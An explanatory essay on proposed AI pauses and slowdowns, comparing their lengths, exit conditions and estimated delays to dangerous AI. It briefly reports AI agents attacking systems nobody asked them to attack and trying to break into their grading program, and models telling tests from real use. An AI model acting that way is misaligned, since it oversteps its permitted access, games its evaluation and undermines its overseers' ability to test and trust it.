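# How long AI slowdowns might last, and how the value of safety research depends on the years they buy

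## What is an AI pause, and what does it mean to buy research time?

An AI pause is a stop to improving the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems, for a fixed or open-ended period. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. Slowdown, or pacing, is a broader term for any measure that makes dangerous capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. Examples include a pause and a cap on the computing power that companies may use for research. People who favour these measures mostly want time for governments and the public to prepare, and for researchers to work out how to keep very capable systems safe.

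### Frontier AI and alignment research

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls models and systems "general-purpose" if they can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing code, producing images and answering expert questions in science. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the leading systems. They train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on enormous amounts of data, then refine its behaviour with further training. Progress comes from more and better chips, algorithms that get more out of the same chips, and data. A rule that stops work on one of these inputs may leave the others free to improve, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on which inputs it covers.

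Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Some definitions are stricter. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, uses the word only for AI that is much better than the best humans. No such system exists yet. An earlier milestone is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of developing better AI systems. Progress could speed up sharply from there, since each generation of systems would build the next.

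Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to make sure they still do so once they are more capable than the people checking them. This is difficult partly because developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. A model can score well by pursuing the intended goal, but also by pursuing some other goal that happens to produce the same outputs during training. Alignment is one part of safety research, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems in use, and the resilience of society when prevention fails.

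### Why capabilities might outrun safety research

As Joe Carlsmith puts it, the basic argument for slowing down is that researchers need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure that the next stage's systems will be safe. If the next stage comes before they have finished, developers go ahead without knowing whether those systems are safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, places great weight on AI systems' ability to do much of the safety research themselves, but he points out that it still matters how much time those systems have.

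There are signs that the gap is widening. Evidence about risks emerges more slowly than new capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that human operators may struggle to verify that oversight.

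Meanwhile, AI has begun to speed up its own development. In mid-2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this acceleration as one of two reasons he came to favour a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults, which he thought might be only 6–12 months away.

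Many people in the AI industry now support at least having the option to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have that option. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026).

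Supporters of slowing AI disagree about how much time is enough. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, because of the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that many years are necessary, and that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China. Much of this dispute is about how long alignment research will take. Lifland does not believe that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI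 helping. If he is right, a slowdown of a year or two would not be long enough to solve the main problem.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The "one-year" in "a one-year pause" is the pause's official length, the period for which the rule is in force. It doesn't measure how much time researchers would get. At least three other quantities matter, and each can differ widely from the official length.

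- **Years bought** are the delay that the pause causes in the arrival of dangerous AI.
- **Serial research time gained** is the extra calendar time in which researchers can carry out steps that must follow one another. If an experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, doubling the staff does not halve the wait. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, included this "serial depth" among the reasons why the value of such work depends on when people do it.
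- **Total research effort** is the number of researcher-years that people (or AI systems doing equivalent work) put in before dangerous AI arrives. It depends on how many are working as well as on how long they have.

The delay a pause causes can be much shorter than its official length. Lifland estimates that if a company postponed one large training run by six weeks while continuing the rest of its research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay can also be longer than the official length, as with a waiting period, which is a required gap between finishing a model and using it to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period for every new model, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, because the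 small delays add up from one model to the next.

A made-up example shows how much all four can differ. Suppose 1,000 people work full time on AI safety, and dangerous systems would arrive in three years if nobody intervened. A government then orders a twelve-month stop. The table gives four ways the year might go, with the gains in time and effort measured against no stop.

| What happens | Official length | Years bought | Serial time gained | Extra research effort |
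|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capability work freezes and later resumes where it left off | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1,000 researcher-years |
| Only training stops; chips and algorithms improve, and companies later make up eight months | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | about 330 researcher-years |
| The same, but companies also lend 3,000 engineers to safety work for the year | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | about 3,330 researcher-years |
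| All capability work freezes, but safety researchers wait nine months for permission to run experiments | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 250 researcher-years |

A complete freeze is probably the hardest kind of pause to bring about. Governments can find large data centres, but research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, as Carlsmith stresses. If this research continues while training stops, the result is an overhang, in which chips, data or methods accumulate and allow faster progress once the pause ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, such a catch-up requires both that the restriction ends suddenly (or companies find a way around it) and that progress can return largely to where it would have been. In the table, companies recover eight months, on the assumption that both conditions hold to a considerable extent.

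Lending engineers to safety work multiplies the effort by ten but adds no serial time. Whether that beats a complete freeze depends on how easily the research can be divided. For work that many people can do side by side, 3,330 researcher-years in four extra months are worth more than 1,000 in twelve. If experiments must run one after another and each takes half a year, the freeze leaves time for two more, while lending engineers leaves time for none. Large numbers of AI systems doing research may run into the same limit. Epoch AI, a research institute, considers how far constraints on dividing up research could slow or even prevent an explosion of technological growth after automation. It also notes that AI systems may improve in research judgement much faster than people do, so automation could bring better judgement as well as more researchers.

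The nine months of waiting for permission are based on a concern that the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised in a 2023 debate on pausing. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on the debate, reports her prediction that safety research would also come to need government approval and would slow down substantially. A regime could avoid this by exempting safety work, but much safety research also teaches people how to build more capable systems.

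None of the four quantities measures when the extra time falls, and delays of the same length may not be equally useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger models. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, describes "critical windows", ranges of capability in which preparation does the most good because the danger is close but has not yet arrived. A six-month pause that ends well before such a window opens may delay the window without lengthening it, giving researchers six more months but no extra time with the models they most need to study.

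### Fixed-term pauses, conditional halts and continuous slowdowns

Slowdowns also differ in their exit condition, meaning the date, test, decision or event that ends them.

A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, and the best-known example is the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The length of such a pause is known from the start, but how much it would delay AI development is uncertain. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the 2023 debate expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case the pause would have delayed nothing. A known end date also lets companies plan for the restart.

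A conditional halt ends when stated criteria are met, whatever the date. Nobody knows its official length in advance, and it depends partly on how quickly research done during the halt meets the criteria. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve the problem before the race resumes. He prefers a condition that applies again at each new level of capability, together with a workable procedure for approving the next step, which he calls "green-lighting". A regime with no such procedure may be simpler, but he thinks it will be hard to sustain for decades, and it doesn't specify how development could ever continue.

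In a continuous slowdown, capabilities keep growing, but more slowly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one version, in which companies must devote most of their computing power to serving customers and a further share to published safety research, leaving little for improving their models. The official length of such a rule is a poor guide to its effect, because a mild limit could stay in force for five years and delay progress by only a few months. It is more useful to estimate the total delay and how it is spread over the different levels of capability.

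In practice, there is no sharp line between the three. felipecalerof treats pausing and slowing as degrees of braking, and suggests that the best policy might be to slow AI down as it approaches a critical window, hold it there for a while, and then let it grow slowly again. The longest managed slowdowns now under discussion would delay superintelligence by many years. One AI Futures Project plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), aims for 2040.

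### Research that takes months and research that takes a decade

How much extra time helps depends on what researchers are trying to finish. One priority that Casper and Mindermann list is a new test of whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. A team has to write realistic tasks, check that skilled people can solve them, run the models and study the results. This could plausibly take a few months, and several teams can build different tests at once, so even a short delay is enough for another round of new tests.

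Long-horizon research programmes, at the other end, are safety research expected to take several years or more to produce a usable result. One example is human intelligence enhancement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt that people at present levels of intelligence can solve alignment, want to use a long halt to produce researchers who can. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it works through changes to biological brains. Scientists would have to develop the methods and use them to produce people with enhanced abilities, who could then begin work on alignment. AI might speed up the biological research, but it would do much less to speed up the alignment work, which would still proceed at the speed of human thought.

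Suppose such a programme takes exactly ten years and dangerous AI is three years away. The programme then needs a seven-year delay to finish in time. A shorter delay would help only if the partial results turned out to be useful. The cyberattack test is ready before any delay begins, and each year of delay improves it further.

A year of delay does not add a fixed amount of safety. Its value may depend on when it comes and what research is being done. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers can get the easiest results first. The AI Futures Project puts a higher value on time late in the acceleration, when more capable AI systems can help with the work. For a programme that needs a decade, nearly all the value may come from the tenth year, which lets it finish.

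## How long would the proposed pauses last, and what would end them?

If dangerous AI is three years away, a ten-year research programme needs a seven-year delay, and only the longest published proposals come close to offering one. The shortest is a 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for its own new models. The 2023 open letter called for at least six months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several proposals have no end date, including the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal from October 2025, and an international agreement drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

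The lengths in the table are official ones, except for Plan A, whose ten years are years bought.

| Proposal | Length | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial waiting period (November 2026) | 14 days for each new frontier model | Use of the new model to develop more capable ones | Research with older models | The date |
| Anthropic's delayed training run (November 2026) | At least six weeks | The start of training for the next generation | Other research | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own safety progress, from January |
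| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period (November 2026) | 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model, at first | As in the trial, but at every frontier company | Research with older models | The date, which an agency could move back |
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (March 2023) | At least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Other research, and use of existing systems | No stated test |
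| "Pacing the Frontier" employee letter (July 2026) | None given | Nothing yet | Everything | Not applicable |
| AI 2040: Plan A (July 2026) | Ten years' delay | Progress beyond roughly top-human level in the mid-2030s | Slower development up to that level | Confidence that superintelligence can be safe |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | No end date | Development of superintelligence | Other AI | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
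| MIRI researchers' draft agreement (November 2025) | No end date | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Existing applications and small training runs | Ability to proceed without catastrophic risk |
| Yudkowsky's and Soares's halt (2023 and 2025) | Unlimited | Large training runs everywhere | Perhaps AI trained only for biology | A solution to alignment |

### Waiting periods and a late training run

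The three shortest measures all come from Amodei's November essay. Two are waiting periods, which he proposes to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation. Companies have done this in mild forms for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. In the extreme form, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor would build the next. In a passage that Lifland reproduces, Amodei writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

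He uses the waiting period to separate the mild forms from the extreme one. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", no company could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Research would continue with older models in the meantime, and under this wording a company could still sell the new model or use it for safety work.

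Amodei compares the rule to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods can keep a nuclear reaction under control without shutting the reactor down. The comparison suggests that he wants the wait mainly to limit the speed of development, and only secondarily to give researchers time for a particular task.

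The effect of the wait will depend a good deal on what counts as "significantly greater". If a company improves its best model slightly every week, with no single improvement being significant, the wait might never apply, even though the model would be far more capable by the end of the year. When Lifland estimates the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait, he assumes that it covers every incremental improvement, and he calls his assumptions generous.

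Anthropic is imposing a pause on itself without waiting for a law. For 14 days after it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He argues that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. The newspaper says the pause is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends because AI companies have to balance safety against investors who want new models quickly.

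The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) reads Amodei's essay as saying that he would like the longer wait but will not adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström objects that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether and raise the alarm, a position its supporters call SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. I expect much of the practical disagreement to depend on what competitors would do. A lone stop could gain a lot of time if they took it as a warning and slowed down too, but it might gain very little if they simply took the lead.

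The six-week delay applies only to a single training run. Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Other research continues. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others. Amodei says the delay helped the company reassign people and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

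Most of this gain is probably in effort rather than serial time, since six weeks leaves room for few successive experiments.

The delay lasts until January, and Anthropic will extend it if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. The company has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices, but Anthropic will still decide whether to resume.

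In remarks reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. If a company leads its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. This is a reasonable measure of what the company gives up, but not of whether six weeks is long enough for the alignment work.

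### The 2023 letter and its six months

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

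In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that the pause would affect only the very few companies able to train models more powerful than GPT-4. Other research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation. Such a threshold would have left companies free to improve their algorithms and buy chips for the next run.

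The signatories had a long list of things to do with the time. AI labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and which would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Policymakers, meanwhile, would speed up work on:

- new regulators, and tracking of large pools of computing power
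- watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic
- auditing, certification and liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to handle economic and political disruption

Nobody could have finished all this in six months, and the institute admitted that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer", so on its view the six months were for getting started. It mainly hoped that companies would use the break to agree on how to proceed more safely. It also thought that the call for a pause could build the political will for slower reforms.

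The institute did not explain in the letter or its published answers why it chose six months rather than three or twelve. It came closest in responding to the concern that other countries would overtake the United States, when it said that six months was too short for them to catch up. That is a reason to keep a pause short, but it does not show that six months would be enough for the work.

The institute also pointed to a precedent in biology. In July 1974 leading scientists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and drew up rules under which the research could resume. The interval was about seven months, close to the length of the proposed AI pause, though the institute did not say it based its figure on this. The biologists had a much narrower task,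 needing rules for only one class of laboratory experiments.

The letter does not make clear what would have ended the AI pause. It called for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum but no end date. Elsewhere in the letter, the signatories wrote that powerful AI systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, but they did not make the end of the pause depend on this. If the safety protocols had been half written in September, when the six months were up, one company could have resumed training because the minimum had passed, while another could have read the same letter as a reason to wait.

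The question never arose because the letter failed to secure a pause in work on the most ambitious systems, as The Guardian (2023) reported six months later. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, said he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. The institute had believed from the start that AI companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going. It thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, but the companies made no such commitment. Even Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, earlier in the month the letter was published.

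By September more than 30,000 people had signed the letter. The institute judged it partly by its effect on politics. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reports that since the letter's publication the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter. The European law had been in preparation since 2021, and the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have drawn politicians' attention anyway. The letter delayed no training run, but it may have made later proposals easier to discuss.

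### The ability to slow down, and Amodei's case against stopping

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that employees of the leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks only for the ability to slow down. It therefore sets no length or exit condition, and no AI development would stop when a government accepted it. The 2023 signatories wanted a verifiable pause but did not say how anyone would verify it. The employees want the verification tools to exist first, and a government that had them could use them for a pause of two months or ten years.

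Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September. In Amodei's essay, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, and it examines the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
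2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of the steps has a duration. The "extra year or two" in the essay is the delay Amodei hopes for before models reach critical levels of capability, and Gould and Bostock calculate that his waiting periods would fall well short of it. Besides waiting periods, his November proposals for legislation would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This would be a conditional halt for the model concerned, and it could last any length of time. Amodei therefore accepts that particular models may have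 to be halted, though he objects to halting the whole field.

One of the three reasons Amodei gives in his November essay for rejecting a general stop is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The United States leads China by about a year at most, and could lose that lead during a long stop of its own. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a stop that China joins, provided each side can check on the other. Amodei favours seeking agreement with China on safety, but he would keep export controls and he takes the problem of verification seriously.

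Another reason is the benefit of AI, above all in medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he is keenly aware of the harm a delay can do.

Finally, he believes that developers can build AI safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Well-built AI would also help defend against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He adds that a careful company can draw the rest of the industry towards better practices, especially if it is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever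 came to believe that safe development was impossible.

This last belief seems to be the main reason Amodei disagrees with the people who want a longer pause. Lifland shares the worry about losing to China, but he sees an immediate pause partly as a way to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race ahead regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His initial pause would end with either a deal or the failure of the talks, so its length would depend largely on diplomacy.

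### Plan A's ten years

Plan A is one of the deals Lifland has in mind. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as a scenario forecast that laid out one concrete possible future year by year and then month by month. *AI 2040* also describes a possible future, but one the group wants governments to bring about.

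Under the plan, an international agreement slows AI development, but capabilities still rise to around the level of the best human experts and stay near it in the mid-2030s. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would. The agreement might have to last longer than the ten-year delay it produces. If it took effect in 2028, for example, governments would have to maintain it for twelve years.

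The plan puts much of the extra time at a stage when AI systems could work alongside the best human researchers. A halt today would leave safety researchers with only today's models. But pausing at the later stage is more dangerous, because the systems in use would be far more capable than today's and close to even stronger ones. For years, governments would have to prevent every company and country from building those stronger systems.

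The year 2040 is a date in a scenario. Lifland describes the underlying goal as preventing existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If researchers reached that point in 2036, there would be less reason to wait until 2040. If they had not reached it by 2040, the goal would call for a longer delay, although Plan A expresses doubt that a much longer stop would hold.

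### Halts with no end date

The Future of Life Institute's position has hardened since 2023. In October 2025 it organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

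Both conditions have to hold, so the ban would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe but most of the public still opposed it. Because the ban is "not lifted before" the conditions hold, they are a minimum, much like the six months in the earlier letter, and governments would not have to lift the ban once the conditions were met. The statement gives no way of measuring either consensus or public support, which leaves open who would decide that the conditions had been met.

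The ban is also narrow in that it covers only superintelligence. Developers could still build other AI, including systems just short of superintelligence. The signatories leave lawmakers to decide when work on a very capable model becomes work on superintelligence.

The MIRI researchers' draft, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is much more specific. Lifland links to it when he mentions Plan S, the complete international stop. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors smaller ones down to 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the model that served as the threshold in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the limit. The coalition would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder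 to enforce, which addresses the problem of algorithms improving while training stops. People could keep using safe existing AI applications.

Scher and colleagues want this halt to last until AI development can proceed without risks such as human extinction, international instability and catastrophic misuse. This condition is demanding because it covers the behaviour of states and criminals as well as the alignment of AI. A technical solution to alignment would not be enough if governments still expected superintelligence to start a war. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make its limits less effective.

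Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already argued in *Time* in 2023 that a moratorium on large training runs had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The only exemption he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology, and he was willing to drop it if it complicated matters. He declined to sign the six-month letter, which he thought better than nothing but far too weak. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares suggest limiting unmonitored hardware to the equivalent of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

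An unlimited halt need not be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence could solve alignment, which would remove their main reason for continuing the halt. They do not say when that will be, but Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 article that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its capabilities at the time, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could well take at least half as long. Thirty years is three times the delay in Plan A and sixty times the six-month pause that he declined to endorse.

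## How much delay does a pause of a given length produce?

A pause gives safety researchers more time only if it delays dangerous AI, and some measures delay it far more than others of similar length. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run gains only two or three days, while a 14-day wait for every new model would add about four weeks before AI could do nearly all white-collar work.

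### Research that continues during a pause

A rule against training leaves companies free to improve their algorithms and data. When Anthropic starts its postponed run in January, it can use whatever its researchers have learned since November, which makes up for some of the lost time straight away.

A limit on pretraining has a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on a minimum perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not go below it until they can understand and monitor AI better. He admits that this would miss advances outside pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the limit would do some good but less than other proposals, partly because companies could game the measure.

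Governments could try to slow the research itself by limiting the computing power available for it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation each took to develop. Among those that needed significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. If that trend continues, a fixed limit will block more of these innovations each year. Innovations that need little computation would still get through, and Barnett is sceptical of relying on such limits alone.

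Researchers can also keep using the AI systems they already have during a pause. Gould and Bostock give this as the main reason a waiting period has only a modest effect, since the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one being held back. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If a pause started now, researchers would keep AI's help unless the rule also restricted the use of existing models.

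### Developers outside the rule

Suppose American companies would build dangerous AI in January 2028 and Chinese companies would build it nine months later, in October. If the United States passes a law that slows its own companies by a year and nothing changes in China, the law delays dangerous AI by nine months, because a Chinese company would still build it in October. A stricter American law would not lengthen the delay. The delay cannot exceed the regulated companies' lead over their nearest unregulated rival unless that rival also slows down.

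The AI Futures Project expects that a slowdown by American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American models, and they could also steal American models and algorithms, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic still. He argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months of research. As AI takes over more of the research, the extra chips speed up American progress by running more AI researchers and experiments. With a ninth of the chips, Chinese companies might need much longer than nine months to cover the last stretch on their own. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for example if export controls failed or China pooled its computing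 power while American companies could not.

### What the AI Futures Project's model predicts

The project simulates AI research in which better AI systems speed up the work of building their successors. The modellers add a policy to the simulation and estimate how much later each milestone arrives. Many inputs are uncertain, so the project reports the median of a distribution of results.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI research will be fully automated in 2027. On that forecast, a rule that began in January 2027 would have little time to take effect before full automation.

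The table's first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock, who ran the project's latest model themselves.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
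| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next. Suppose a company builds four models in a row, and each one doubles the speed of research on the next. Without a rule, the models take eight, four, two and one months. Now suppose a rule makes the company wait two months before using each new model for research, so it has to keep using the previous one until then.

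| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

After finishing the first model, the company works for two months at its old speed and completes a quarter of the second model, when it could have completed half. It then needs three more months for the rest, and so finishes a month late. The same loss recurs with each later model. In general:

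delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If a new AI model would double the speed of research, waiting to use it delays the company by half the length of the wait, compared with about an eleventh if the model would add only a tenth to the speed. Waiting periods therefore cause little delay while AI helps research only slightly, and much more once each new model speeds it up greatly. A late pretraining run is a single interruption, so its delay doesn't build up over repeated waits. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay, but even if the true figure were three times as large, it would be about a week.

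These numbers are much less certain than they look. Lifland says that the estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait have "high uncertainty" and are medians of wide distributions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that AI will improve only slowly at judging whether a result that looks good in tests will matter in real use, because this skill is hard to train. In its model, which is related to the one behind these estimates, AI automates nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If the skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves twenty months earlier, to June 2027, close to the project's own median of July. That shift is far longer than any delay in the tables.

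The estimated delay can still be right if the forecast date is wrong, because the delay is the difference between the dates forecast with and without the pause. But the delay also depends on how much each new AI system speeds up research, and the two forecasting models differ on this.

The project's model also assumes that a pause would not change the growth of computing power. A company that could not use its newest model might buy more chips for experiments, which would make up some of the lost time. Investors might also lose patience and pay for fewer chips, which would lengthen the delay.

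The waiting-period estimates are probably also too high because a real law would not apply the wait to every incremental improvement. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule that would cover a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Smaller improvements would be exempt and could speed up research during the wait.

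### Waiting periods and limits on computing power

The main alternative to a waiting period is a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that spends 64% of its computing power on such research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration expected once AI does the research, by a year. That is several times the delay from a 60 to 90 day wait, but they think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

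A simple formula helps to explain the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research from 64% to 15%, research loses about three-quarters of its computing power. With the same amount of research labour, software progress would fall to about 52% of its former speed. In practice it would fall further, because the AIs doing research run on the same chips. If labour shrank in the same proportion as computing power, progress would fall to about 23% of its former speed. A waiting period reduces only the quality of AI labour, not the computing power available for research. If it cut effective labour by a fifth, progress would slow by about 12%.

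Tadepalli also uses this kind of model to question METR's figure of 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more computing power too, and the extra chips would then explain some of the acceleration. With this adjustment, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

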